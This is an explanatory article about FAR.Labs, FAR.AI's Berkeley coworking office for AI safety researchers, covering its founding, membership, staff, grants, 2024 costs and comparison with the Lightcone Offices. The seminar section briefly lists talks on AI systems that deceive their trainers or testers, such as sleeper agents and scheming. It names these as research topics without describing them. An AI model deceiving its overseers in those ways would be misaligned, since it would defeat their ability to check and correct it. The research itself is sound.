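# FAR.Labs: FAR.AI's Berkeley coworking space for AI safety researchers

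## How FAR.Labs began and how membership works

FAR.Labs is a shared office in downtown Berkeley, California, for people and organizations working on AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, opened the office in March 2023 and still runs it.

Some AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems fail, or for ways to train them to do what people want. Others study laws, standards and international agreements. Many work at universities and AI companies, but some work at very small nonprofits, and some are independent researchers, who have no employer. Independent researchers often live on grants and have to find a desk, a meeting room and colleagues to discuss their work with. A new nonprofit with four staff has similar needs and also has to sign a lease.

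### FAR.AI and its reasons for opening an office

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, and Karl Berzins, now its president, founded the organization in July 2022. As FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency*, it operated as a project of an existing charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, before incorporating in October 2022. It opened FAR.Labs in March 2023.

In *What's New at FAR.AI*, Gleave reported that FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 academic papers by December 2023. Its research covered how well AI systems withstand attacks, how to teach a system what people value, and how to test models for dangerous properties. In the first area, FAR.AI had found weaknesses in Go programs that play far better than any human. It also ran workshops to draw machine-learning researchers into AI safety. Gleave described FAR.AI as an "incubator and accelerator" for AI safety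 research.

Gleave wrote that FAR.AI wanted to cultivate more lines of research than its own researchers and engineers had time for, so it looked for ways to support other organizations, and FAR.Labs was the main one. A shared office can support more projects than the few a senior researcher can supervise, because an operations team that already orders lunch for 12 people can order it for 40.

Ben Goldhaber, then the director of FAR.Labs, set out its aims in the call for members, *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023). Goldhaber called the office "an investment in operations and coordination". One team would look after the rooms, food and equipment so that everyone else could get on with their research. The first aim listed was to make FAR.Labs a good place to work, with few distractions.

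Goldhaber also wanted FAR.Labs to have a warm culture with interesting conversations, and to support collaboration among members, with other safety organizations, and with outside academics and industry researchers. The office was meant to welcome many viewpoints, though membership was only for people working on AI safety or something close to it.

In an update two months later, Gleave put more emphasis on supporting young organizations, describing the goal of FAR.Labs as helping early-stage organizations and research agendas grow by having members share knowledge and support each other. Goldhaber had promised related training for members from 2024, covering research and operational skills, in particular how to build and scale a team.

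These are statements of intent, and both writers had a reason to make the plans sound appealing, since Goldhaber was recruiting members and Gleave was asking for donations. Neither offered evidence that sharing an office speeds up safety research. Their statements do show that FAR.AI aimed to do more than rent out desk space.

### From opening to open call

The office opened in March 2023, around the time the Lightcone Offices, an older shared office in Berkeley, were closing. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, provided support that month, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. For the next six months the FAR.Labs team concentrated on the basics of office, food and equipment. Goldhaber joined after the opening, and FAR.AI's profile, *Ben Goldhaber*, dates his directorship from mid-2023.

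On 29 September 2023, Goldhaber posted a public call for members on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The *FAR AI* page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible, lists the same call under 2 October. When the call went out, FAR.Labs had about 30 members. Most came from four anchor organizations, and the rest included several independent researchers and research teams.

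FAR.AI's history page reportedly gives a different founding date, the third quarter of 2023, but that timeline no longer appears on the current about page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. March is the better date because Goldhaber and Gleave both gave it within the year, and the office had 30 members at the end of September, so it had clearly been running for a while. The later date may refer to the public launch on 29 September, which was in the third quarter, but that is a guess.

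Goldhaber hoped the call would bring in one to three organizations and "perhaps a handful" of independent members, raising the total from 30 people to between 40 and 50. If about five of the newcomers were independent researchers, the new organizations would have had 5 to 15 places to share, so they would have had to be small teams.

### Membership since 2023

FAR.AI has given a membership figure for every year since the office opened:

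- **September 2023:** about 30, in Goldhaber's call for members.
- **December 2023:** about 40, in Gleave's update.
- **2024:** 40 to 50, in FAR.AI's Form 990 for that year. A Form 990 is the yearly public tax return of a US nonprofit, and the data site Siviq reproduces this one.
- **2025:** "over 40 researchers, practitioners, and safety advocates", in a job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, with a closing date of 30 September.
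- **2026:** 40, in another FAR.AI job advertisement, *Head of People*. It carries no date but appears to come from the middle of the year.

FAR.Labs reached the bottom of its target range within about ten weeks of the public call and, according to these figures, has stayed near there since. The small differences between the later numbers probably mean little. The last two come from employer descriptions in job advertisements, which don't need exact counts, so "over 40" one year and "40" the next could refer to the same actual number.

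FAR.AI's staff grew from 12 at the end of 2023 to more than 30 by the time of the 2025 advertisement. Membership of FAR.Labs may have levelled off because the rooms were full, because FAR.AI liked the size, or because few suitable teams applied. FAR.AI has given no reason, but Goldhaber's original target suggests that it never planned for a much larger community.

A bigger uncertainty is who counts as a member. Gleave's 2023 update listed FAR.AI among the organizations that FAR.Labs hosts. If FAR.AI counted all its own staff, they could have made up as many as 12 of the 40 members. By 2025 FAR.AI had more than 30 staff, who could in principle have made up most of the total, although some may work elsewhere. If FAR.AI left its staff out, the office served about 40 outsiders, which is a considerably larger contribution to the field. None of the five figures comes with a breakdown, and it is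 unclear whether they include short-term visitors.

All five figures come from FAR.AI, including the one in the tax return, which is from a written description of the program, not the financial figures. The five are consistent with each other, which is some reassurance, but there is no outside count to check them against.

### How a newcomer gets in

Individuals and organizations can apply through a "Member & Visitor Form" linked from FAR.AI's contact page, *Contact Far.AI*. On its current *Programs* page, FAR.AI invites anyone "committed to advancing trustworthy & secure AI" and gives two examples: a research collaborator who needs somewhere to work on a specific project, and an independent researcher looking for a supportive community.

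Goldhaber's 2023 call was more specific, requiring members to be actively working on AI safety, whether technical or governance, or on a related area such as advocacy, fundraising or field-building (work that helps a research field grow). The newer wording matches a change in how FAR.AI describes itself, which is now as an AI security nonprofit. It may not have changed who gets in, since FAR.AI's advertisements from 2025 and 2026 still describe FAR.Labs as a space for AI safety.

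Neither version explains how FAR.AI chooses among people who qualify. FAR.AI has published no selection criteria beyond the general description, and no figures for how many applicants it accepts. The only stated preference is in a footnote to the 2023 call, where Goldhaber wrote that FAR.Labs hosts several independent researchers but gives priority to organizations. That preference is understandable from an office manager's point of view, but it meant that the people with the fewest alternatives had lower priority, at least in 2023.

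FAR.AI hosts visitors free of charge for up to four weeks. In 2023, Goldhaber planned for grants to cover the cost of outside visitors, programs and workshops, and for members' dues to cover the daily costs of the office. FAR.AI does not state whether a visit can serve as a trial for membership or how soon a visitor may return.

People can also try FAR.Labs for a day by applying to attend a public event. According to the listing for a recent one, *Who Gets a Say in AI?*, FAR.AI sends each guest a door pass the day before. Guests can let themselves in from 9 AM, have a bagel and work, then go to the weekly FAR.AI Seminar at 10, a shared lunch at noon and the main session at 1 PM. They can stay afterwards to work.

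**Longer membership.** After four weeks, a person or team has to pay. FAR.AI prices longer memberships to cover operating costs, which it says keeps them accessible. Its current page lists no fees. It seems to have been more open about pricing in the past, since Gleave's December 2023 update directed readers to a page on "amenities, culture, and pricing".

It is hard to judge how accessible membership is without knowing the price. A price that only covers costs is lower than a commercial office with the same costs would charge to make a profit. It can still be high for someone living on a small grant, because it covers space in downtown Berkeley and two catered meals a day. The *Programs* page mentions no reduced rate for people without an employer. According to Goldhaber, the office ran "at cost/a slight loss" in 2023, and the aim was for members to support it fully.

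The *Programs* page says members get adjustable-height desks, comfortable chairs, 4K monitors, a gigabit network connection at every desk and Wi-Fi throughout the building. They can book rooms ranging from a one-person call booth to a 50-person event space, with whiteboards, screens and video conferencing. Caterers provide lunch and dinner every day, and there are snacks in between. Goldhaber's 2023 description also lists private offices for those who need them, dedicated desks, shared "hot desks", general areas and a gym, though the gym is not on the current list.

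All of this is common in a well-equipped office. The meals may matter more than they seem to, because people from separate organizations eat at the same tables even when they have no reason to attend each other's meetings. Goldhaber named good conversation as one of the best parts of a shared workplace.

### Who runs it

In December 2023 FAR.AI had a three-person operations team, which ran FAR.Labs, supported FAR.AI's research and organized its events. Goldhaber represented the office publicly. The Form 990 for 2024 lists Goldhaber as "Director, FAR.Labs", working 40 hours a week for total pay of $160,701, the fourth-highest among the staff named in the return.

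Goldhaber left as director in early 2025 to help start new organizations at the Future of Life Foundation. In April 2026, he joined Coefficient Giving, which had funded FAR.Labs, to work on the governance of AI companies, according to its staff profile *Ben Goldhaber*.

FAR.AI does not appear to have named another director. An older version of its team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, lists Jessica Lim as Coworking Space Manager but does not list Goldhaber, so it probably dates from after Goldhaber left. Lim, whose background includes interior design, has since moved to FAR.AI's events team, according to the profile *Jessica Lim*.

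FAR.AI advertised the FAR.Labs manager's job in 2025 at $90,000 to $125,000 a year, and the advertisement gives the best picture of what running the space involves. The manager has to be in Berkeley five days a week. They show visitors around, help new members settle in, and rearrange the office when members come and go. They order catering and supplies, deal with cleaners and repairs, control access to the building, and maintain the systems for room bookings and visitor check-in. They help with events of up to 75 people, although the event space holds 50 according to the *Programs* page. They also track how members use the space and how satisfied they are. This information would help outsiders judge FAR.Labs, but FAR.AI's public pages contain none of it.

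The advertisement called for at least two years' experience in office management, hospitality or something similar, and listed knowledge of AI safety as only "nice to have". Liz Ibarra now holds the job, after working on workplace programs at OpenAI and Google, according to the FAR.AI profile *Liz Ibarra*. Another profile, *Office Manager*, describes Jeremy Rich as supporting the office's daily management, although Rich is not on the 2026 team page.

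Hale Guyer, the Community Programs Manager, supports members and visiting guests and finds them resources and connections, as FAR.AI describes in *Hale Guyer*. Guyer was also the contact for guests at the public event with the door passes, and previously worked at the Center for AI Safety, another AI safety nonprofit. The 2026 team page lists Guyer and Lindsay Murachver, the Head of Programs, in the events and programs group, and Ibarra in operations.

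FAR.AI therefore seems to have split Goldhaber's old job between two teams, one for the building and one for the people in it. That is sensible for an office past its start-up phase, but no one's title makes them responsible for FAR.Labs as a whole. FAR.AI has not said publicly which team decides who becomes a member.

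## Resident organizations, seminars and programs

FAR.AI has named very few of the organizations that have worked at FAR.Labs. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (December 2023), Gleave listed FAR.AI itself, AI Impacts, MATS and several independent researchers. A later version of FAR.AI's website showed the logo of one more organization, QURI.

The three organizations that Gleave named were presumably among the four anchor organizations, but neither Gleave nor Goldhaber identified the fourth.

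### Who has worked there

AI Impacts studies how AI is likely to develop and what its effects could be. Co-founder Katja Grace's website describes it as a long-running project on questions that matter for forecasting AI and making decisions about it.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) trains new AI safety researchers by matching them with experienced mentors. After the main program, some scholars stay on for an extension of about four months to finish their research. They can work from FAR.Labs, from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a similar office in London, or remotely. Evidence that MATS scholars worked at FAR.Labs comes from MATS as well as FAR.AI. The figures below are from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. MATS gave percentages for 2024, so the numbers of people in the 2024 row are approximate.

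| Extension | FAR.Labs | LISA | Remote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to January 2024 | 2 | 16 | 7 | 25 |
| April to July 2024 | 4 (11%) | 16 (45%) | 16 (45%) | 36 |

FAR.Labs was a minor site for MATS scholars, partly because of immigration law. Scholars from abroad could get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months but could usually visit the US for only three. London had also long been the main site for the MATS extension, so most of a scholar's friends from the program would be there. Scholars who already lived in the US also tended to prefer working remotely to moving into the Berkeley office, and gave MATS no reason beyond personal preference.

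If MATS was an anchor organization at FAR.Labs in 2023, its staff probably worked there too, since two scholars would not make it one of the main tenants of a 40-person office. Neither MATS nor FAR.AI mentions staff working there. The main MATS summer program that year was in an office next to Constellation, another AI safety workspace in Berkeley.

MATS reported that the scholars who signed up for FAR.Labs or LISA used the offices often, but it gave detailed attendance figures only for London. It also found that about 75% of scholars in the 2024 extension published their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code. Only about four of the 36 scholars worked at FAR.Labs, and MATS did not separate the results by office, so the 75% figure is weak evidence about FAR.Labs.

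The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a nonprofit founded in 2019 to study forecasting and epistemics, or how people form and test their beliefs, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page. Its logo is the only one under the member organizations heading on one version of FAR.AI's *Programs* page. That version uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the grantmaker adopted in late 2025, so QURI was listed there in late 2025 or later. Another version of the page has no member list.

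Goldhaber sits on QURI's board, which may be how QURI came to the office, though FAR.AI doesn't say. QURI was probably not the only member organization besides FAR.AI, since the list seems unfinished: its heading is plural, but only one logo appears below it.

### The FAR.AI Seminar

The FAR.AI Seminar is a weekly talk that people can attend at FAR.Labs or watch remotely, according to FAR.AI's *Events* page. It was already weekly in December 2023, and by then its speakers had come from FAR.AI and AI Impacts, both based in the building, and from outside organizations including Oxford University and the think tank Rethink Priorities.

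The series page, *FAR Seminar*, lists 21 sessions from 14 February 2024 to 28 October 2025, whereas weekly talks would have produced about 90. The list is clearly incomplete, because the page's introduction names Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Sam Bowman as past speakers and neither appears in it. Eighteen of the listed talks fell on a Tuesday, which suggests a regular slot from which FAR.AI posted only some sessions. There may also have been weeks without a talk. The list has nothing between 11 March and 17 June 2025, for example, but doesn't show whether the seminar stopped or FAR.AI just didn't post the talks.

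Most of the listed talks are technical. At least four are about AI systems that deceive the people training or testing them, including Ethan Perez's "Sleeper Agents" and Marius Hobbhahn's "Can you just train models not to scheme?" Five cover policy or advocacy, including the EU's code of practice for AI companies and the role of government AI safety institutes. Tom Tseng spoke about defending Go programs against attack, which FAR.AI also works on, and Kris Brown about category theory, a branch of pure mathematics.

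Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, spoke on 16 April 2024 about how to design AI that is provably safe. Bengio and Goldhaber were also among the co-authors of a paper on this idea, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to the abstract on FAR.AI's profile *Ben Goldhaber*, the approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
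- a safety specification, which sets out which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks mathematically that the AI meets the specification.

For example, an AI that ran a power grid might come with a proof that it would never overload a line. This is a much stronger assurance than testing, which can cover only some of the situations the AI might face. But the proof is about the world model, so if the model leaves out something important about the real grid, the AI can satisfy the proof and still cause a blackout. Bengio's talk may have differed from the paper, but any proof of safety has to deal with this problem.

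Paul Riechers and Adam Shai spoke in June 2024 about Simplex, the research organization they co-founded. Simplex lists the talk as "Building the Science of Predictive systems to Enable AI Safety". According to a description of the project on the funding site Manifund, such a science might explain how a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Some researchers see this as a sign that the model is running its own search for good solutions, which could be dangerous if it searched for the wrong thing. Others think the model is only recognizing which familiar task it has been given.

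The Simplex founders study the question using computational mechanics, a theory of how much an observer can learn about a hidden process from its output. They treat the training data as the output of many separate hidden sources. As the model reads a prompt, it narrows down which source the text probably came from, and its predictions improve. On this account, researchers can describe learning from examples mathematically and measure it, which could help settle the disagreement. Simplex was still studying how AI systems represent the world when Mahalingam (2025) interviewed the two founders in *Understanding intelligence*.

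Some later talks were also mathematical. On 16 September 2025, Jesse Hoogland spoke about singular learning theory and AI safety. The theory deals with models in which many internal settings produce the same behavior, as is common in neural networks. Some safety researchers hope it will show how training shapes what a network learns.

On 28 October, Jacob Hilton spoke about low probability estimation, which means estimating how likely a model is to do something so rare that ordinary testing would miss it. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times, a tester who samples a million answers has only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing one. But a model that answers billions of questions would still fail this way regularly.

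Two talks that August approached AI safety through institutions and society. In "Alignment is social", Gillian Hadfield looked for lessons for AI in how humans become aligned with one another. Aaron Scher presented a proposal for a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a treaty would need a way for countries to check each other's compliance, which Peter Barnett had discussed in a talk a year earlier.

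The list shows that FAR.AI can attract prominent speakers and members could hear about a wide range of work without leaving the building. It doesn't include how many people came or whether the talks changed anyone's research. FAR.AI streams the seminar, so people without a desk at FAR.Labs can hear it too.

There is a little evidence that seminars are better in person. MATS asked scholars in its summer 2023 program, which was not held at FAR.Labs, to rate 23 seminars on a ten-point scale. They rated the in-person ones 0.9 points higher on average than the remote ones. MATS warned that the comparison was unreliable because the in-person speakers were those who happened to live nearby, and scholars chose which talks to attend.

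### Programs for members and new teams

In 2023 FAR.Labs also ran less formal events for members, including lightning talks, talks over lunch, workshops and happy hours. Its current *Programs* page lists regular seminars, workshops and social gatherings. MATS noted that its scholars at FAR.Labs in 2024 could go to talks and other events there and meet more people in the field.

In its Form 990 for 2024, reproduced by Siviq, FAR.AI also reported a "team-in-residence program designed to support new organizations in this field". The name suggests that FAR.AI gave young teams a place in the office for a set period, perhaps with advice or a reduced price. The return doesn't list the teams, how long they stayed, what they received or what became of them, and none of this appears to be public elsewhere. The program isn't on the current *Programs* page, so it may have ended.

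A residency could have been useful to new teams in Berkeley, since, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. But without knowing how many took part, it is impossible to say whether the program supported several young organizations or only gave one of them desk space for a few months.

It is also unclear whether the residency fulfilled Goldhaber's 2023 promise of training, which *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* extended to non-members in AI safety. The residency had a similar purpose, since new organizations have the greatest need to learn how to hire and manage people.

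However, FAR.AI's description of its 2024 activities at FAR.Labs mentions no training. Some may have taken place within the residency or the workshops. Or FAR.AI may have replaced the planned courses with a program for a few teams, which would have been easier for a small staff to run.

FAR.AI has been much more open about how it helped the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries. The forum began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, operating under FAR.AI's legal and charitable status until it obtained its own. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* describes how FAR.AI helped it build capacity and then become independent, as both had always intended.

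FAR.AI itself incubated the Safe AI Forum, but it does not say that the forum's staff worked at FAR.Labs or that the forum took part in the residency.

### Events for people from outside

FAR.Labs has also hosted public events on how the AI safety field relates to everyone else. It held two of them with the Ai Salon, a community founded in San Francisco that organizes small-group discussions about AI. At each, FAR.Labs served dinner before a 90-minute moderated discussion in which the whole group shared a single conversation.

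The pilot session was about why AI safety researchers struggle to reach the public, and the Ai Salon's event page records 20 attendees. The organizers suggested that many people find warnings about human extinction too abstract or overwhelming. They thought that campaigns about present-day harms deal with concrete problems, but that people feel powerless to do anything about them. Participants were to discuss whether talk of extinction puts off people who care about current harms, and what AI safety could learn from public communication about climate change, health and nuclear safety.

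At another session, on who pays for AI safety work, the Ai Salon asked participants to consider whether money from philanthropists, governments and companies favors some research agendas over others, which organizations miss out, and how funding could become more diverse. The organizers were particularly interested in how the flow of money toward technical research and catastrophic risks affects work on nearer-term harms.

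The subject was a pointed choice for FAR.Labs, which has received money from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. The choice also fits Goldhaber's early aim of making the office welcoming to many viewpoints. The session was part of a planned series on public outreach, and the partners intended to pilot two more, on policy and institutional reform and on AI and collective well-being.

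People had to apply to attend the Ai Salon evenings. Space was limited, and the hosts chose attendees partly by how much interest and passion they showed in their registration answers.

The day with the AI Safety Awareness Project was more relaxed, and guests could come for all or part of it, according to the listing *Who Gets a Say in AI?* The nonprofit runs free workshops about AI for police forces, libraries, churches, universities and the general public. Six of its people were due to speak for an hour after lunch about what they had built, what works with a general audience and what help they needed.

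The day pass also let guests into that morning's FAR.AI Seminar, where Jamie Joyce was to present a draft AI bill for open discussion.

The day's theme was that people in the field talk mostly to each other, and the people AI will affect most rarely take part. But the invitation addressed readers as people already working in AI safety and asked them to find out where they could help. The afternoon was about police officers, librarians and churchgoers, and there is no sign that the organizers expected many of them to attend.

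## What FAR.Labs costs and how it compares with similar offices

Grants and membership fees pay for FAR.Labs. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made two grants to the office. The first, in March 2023, was $280,000 for office space, according to the funder's grants database. The second, in 2024, was $1.7 million over three years, according to Good Ventures.

Between the two grants, Goldhaber said the office roughly broke even and aimed to rely fully on its members. The second grant, $1.7 million over three years, is hard to reconcile with that aim. Goldhaber's plan did allow for grants to fund programs and visitors, but about $567,000 a year is a lot to spend on seminars and guests. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* also lists a separate $1.8 million grant from the same funder to FAR.AI in April 2024 for events and outreach. Some of the FAR.Labs money therefore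 probably pays for rent and meals.

The larger grant should run out in 2027, and FAR.AI has not announced a renewal. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported new commitments from Coefficient Giving and several other funders. It planned to double its research team, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. The announcement mentions FAR.Labs only among past achievements, as "a hub for AI safety innovation". FAR.AI gave no breakdown of the money, so some may still go to the office. FAR.AI could also pay for the office itself for a while, since it ended 2024 with about $7.7 million free of donor restrictions and a year's worth of the grant is about 7% of that.

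### The 2024 accounts

The best evidence on costs is FAR.AI's Form 990 for 2024. Siviq reproduces the figures, and FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* links to the original return, which is more reliable if the two differ.

FAR.AI spent $1,142,509 on the coworking program that year, about 15% of its program spending. It spent more on each of its other programs mentioned here: research, events and grants to other researchers. With 40 to 50 members, the coworking program cost between $22,900 and $28,600 per member, or roughly $1,900 to $2,400 a month.

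FAR.AI as a whole spent $517,275 on premises and $433,422 on meals and catering. If all of that had gone to FAR.Labs, it and Goldhaber's pay would make up 97% of the program's cost. Some of it probably went to the large workshops FAR.AI also ran that year, where it presumably fed the attendees. Even so, rent and food probably make up most of the program's cost.

FAR.Labs's income is less clear because FAR.AI did not divide its earned revenue among programs. That revenue was $429,091, up from $339,412 in 2023. The table shows how much of FAR.Labs's costs would have been covered if all of the earned revenue and a third of the larger grant had gone to it.

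| Item | Amount | Share of program cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coworking program, 2024 | $1,142,509 | 100% |
| All of FAR.AI's earned revenue | $429,091 | 38% |
| One third of the $1.7 million grant | $566,667 | 50% |
| Remaining gap | $146,751 | 13% |

The 38% is a maximum because the $429,091 may include consulting fees. FAR.AI charges AI companies for consulting, and in 2024 it tested leading AI systems for weaknesses. It caps income from for-profit developers at 10% of its total revenue, which came to $2.4 million in 2024, so the entire $429,091 could have been consulting fees without exceeding the cap. The 50% is also uncertain, because the funder may not have paid in equal parts and the grant may not have covered all of 2024.

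The cost figure includes the weekly seminar and the team-in-residence program, so it overstates the cost of providing a desk. But it leaves out FAR.AI's general management costs, a proportional share of which would add about $165,000.

FAR.AI's own use of the building could matter more than either. An organization doesn't pay rent to itself, so if FAR.AI charged its staff's space to the coworking program, the accounts would show a cost with no matching income. If a third of the members were FAR.AI staff, for example, the outside members' share of the cost would be about $762,000, and earned revenue could have covered up to 56% of it. The office would then have been closer to supporting itself than the table suggests. But FAR.AI may have charged its staff's space to its research program, in which case the table doesn't need this correction.

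On any of these readings, the members were still some way from supporting the office fully in 2024.

The accounts also allow a rough estimate of the unlisted membership fees. If all earned revenue had come from 40 to 50 paying members, the average fee would have been about $715 to $895 a month. The real average could be lower if some of the revenue came from consulting, or higher if some members were FAR.AI staff who paid nothing.

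### How other offices compare

The closest comparison is with the Lightcone Offices, which opened in Berkeley in August 2021. Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, ran them for people working on existential risk and for the overlapping communities of effective altruists and LessWrong rationalists. When the offices closed, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran them, gave rough costs in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. Lightcone's staff time added around $75,000 a year.

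That comes to about $1.4 million a year. A commenter on the post got $2.22 million by mistaking the yearly staff cost for a monthly one.

More than 100 people had near-permanent access, so the cost was at most $14,000 per person, about half the FAR.Labs figure. But someone with a keycard may come in only once a week, so the cost per occupied desk could have been much higher.

The individual bills are more alike. Lightcone spent about $420,000 a year on food and drink, close to FAR.AI's $433,422. It spent $840,000 on rent, but Habryka and Pace thought this was about 1.5 times what was necessary, because they had rented flexible space from WeWork instead of signing a long lease. Without that premium, the rent would have been about $560,000, compared with the $517,275 FAR.AI spent on premises. FAR.Labs therefore doesn't look extravagant for a Berkeley office with catered food, though it serves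 fewer people.

| Office | Main purpose | Who can use it | Known costs, prices or grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.Labs, Berkeley | Daily workspace for AI safety | Applicants working in the field; visitors free for up to four weeks | $1.14 million in 2024 |
| Lightcone Offices, Berkeley (2021 to 2023) | Daily workspace for existential risk and related communities | People Lightcone invited, and their guests | About $1.4 million a year |
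| Lighthaven, Berkeley | Events and residential programs | Program participants; 10 to 20 permanent residents | Mostly charges its users |
| Constellation, Berkeley | Workspace for AI safety | Members, visiting fellows and short-term visitors | – |
| Mox, San Francisco | Workspace and events for AI safety, effective altruism and tech start-ups | Individuals, teams and outside programs | Private office from $3,200 a month for four |
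| LISA, London | Workspace for AI safety | Researchers and other professionals, including MATS scholars | £640,000 grant over two years |

Lightcone next built Lighthaven on the site of a Berkeley hotel. It is more of a conference venue than an office. FAR.Labs is more specialized than both Lighthaven and Mox. Mox admits a broader range of people than FAR.Labs and is much larger. Its founders planned for 100 to 200 people in 20,000 square feet.

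Prices for similar offices are rarely available, but Mox says it charges $800 a month for each person in a private office after the first four, with round-the-clock access and subsidized meals. This is within the estimated range for the average FAR.Labs fee and less than half of what FAR.Labs costs to run per member. However, the fee may not cover Mox's own costs, since Mox has also raised donations.

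The public figure for LISA is an Open Philanthropy grant equivalent to $821,248 over two years, or about $411,000 a year, compared with about $567,000 a year for FAR.Labs. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy granted $7,644,020 to lease and refurbish a coworking office near Harvard, according to its *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space*. It also reports later giving Trajectory Labs about $250,000 for AI safety office space and events in Toronto. These sums don't show the cost of supporting one researcher, since each grant may cover only part of an office's budget.

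### The link with the Lightcone closure

Lightcone set 24 March 2023 as the last day of its offices, and FAR.Labs opened the same month. There is better evidence than the timing that the two events were connected. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organizations whose main office was at Lightcone: FAR.AI, AI Impacts and a start-up called Encultured. FAR.AI was about to lose its office, and by the end of 2023 AI Impacts was working at FAR.Labs.

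A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* also understood that the organizations there had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funding that supported Lightcone. The commenter didn't name the office or the funder, but Coefficient Giving's first grant to FAR.Labs, made that March, fits the description well.

FAR.Labs was very probably a replacement, at least for FAR.AI and AI Impacts, though FAR.AI, its funder and Lightcone have not said so. There is no evidence that Encultured, an obvious guess for the fourth anchor organization, was at FAR.Labs.

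If this is right, it weakens the argument that these organizations needed FAR.Labs, because any that could find a new office in a few weeks would probably have found somewhere to work without it. But it strengthens the argument that shared offices are useful, because the organizations had just spent time in one and apparently wanted another. They also had an alternative, since Pace offered to introduce tenants to WeWork, where an office cost $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks.

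### The case for a shared office

Anyone with money can rent a desk elsewhere, so the value of FAR.Labs depends on what its members gain from each other and from not having to run an office.

Some users of the Lightcone Offices described this kind of benefit. One, who had worked there during a summer MATS program, said that being able to talk to many alignment researchers had more than tripled how fast they learned. This was a personal impression, and the comparison was with a place that had no other alignment researchers. The training program may also have contributed to the faster learning, and a newcomer has more to gain from such conversations than an established team does.

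Pace interviewed 13 individual users and the three leaders for about 45 minutes each, and learned of good effects that Lightcone had not known about. The interviews left Pace more hopeful about building something for the community in future, even while closing the offices.

There is little outside opinion of FAR.Labs itself, but it is favorable. In January 2025, the founders of Mox called Constellation, FAR Labs and Lighthaven "fantastic for bringing people together and cultivating a community", in Manifund's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025). They were applying for money to open a coworking space, so they needed to persuade readers that such spaces do some good. They had also prepared the document for the Open Philanthropy team whose area covered the second FAR.Labs grant, which gave them another reason not to criticize FAR.Labs.

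The same application implies that all three offices are in the wrong city. OpenAI, Anthropic and many start-ups and investors are based in San Francisco. In *Fundraising for Mox*, Austin (2025) described asking leaders at FAR.Labs, Constellation, Lighthaven and Open Philanthropy why the AI safety hubs were all in Berkeley. Nobody had a good answer, and everyone hoped somebody else would open one in San Francisco. Mox opened there and had more than 40 members within about two months, roughly as many as FAR.Labs. It later offered staff of partner organizations, including FAR.AI, two free visits a month.

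The strongest outside endorsement of FAR.Labs is probably Coefficient Giving's decision to fund it a second time, with much more money. The funder had a year of results to look at and no incentive to praise the project undeservedly. But its public grant descriptions are only one or two sentences long and give no reasons, so outsiders can't tell what impressed it.

### Why Lightcone's staff had doubts

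Habryka and Pace knew this kind of office well, and they decided to stop running one, partly for practical reasons. Pace thought that looking after an office's culture needed at least a fifth of the working week, and ideally half, and Lightcone had a second site to manage. It was also hard to experiment with an office, because once people have desks, the organizers have mostly promised to provide a basic service and keep out of the way.

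Pace was disappointed by how little people did for each other, with some exceptions such as a series of math talks. Pace also saw few new projects come out of the office except between people who had known each other for a long time. This bears directly on the main argument for a shared office, which is that useful things happen when strangers meet over lunch.

They were also unhappy about who got in. In the last year, Pace had often given people places because they were in good standing in the effective altruism world, with well-known research or support from a major funder. Pace had come to doubt that such standing was a sign of good work or good character. Habryka worried that the offices had created an inner circle, and regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were a little socially awkward. Many researchers had told Habryka that they thought more clearly after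 leaving Berkeley.

Habryka's largest doubt was whether the community should grow at all. The offices were meant to help everyone in it work faster, which made sense only if the community was doing good overall. Habryka had been losing confidence in that for some time when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, collapsed amid fraud in November 2022.

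The argument about AI was roughly that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some of their safety research had also made AI easier to sell. Habryka's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes a chatbot more helpful and better behaved, and so more attractive to customers and investors. If the community's main effect had been to bring dangerous AI closer, giving its members better offices would make things worse.

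Habryka thought the probability of harm was high enough to make the effort and money hard to justify, though he did not claim to be sure of it. Several commenters disagreed. One, who had become much more optimistic about making AI safe, thought Lightcone's influence had been large and good. Another accepted that the community had sped up AI by about five years. Habryka put the probability of a speed-up of more than ten years at about 3%.

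### How far the doubts apply to FAR.Labs

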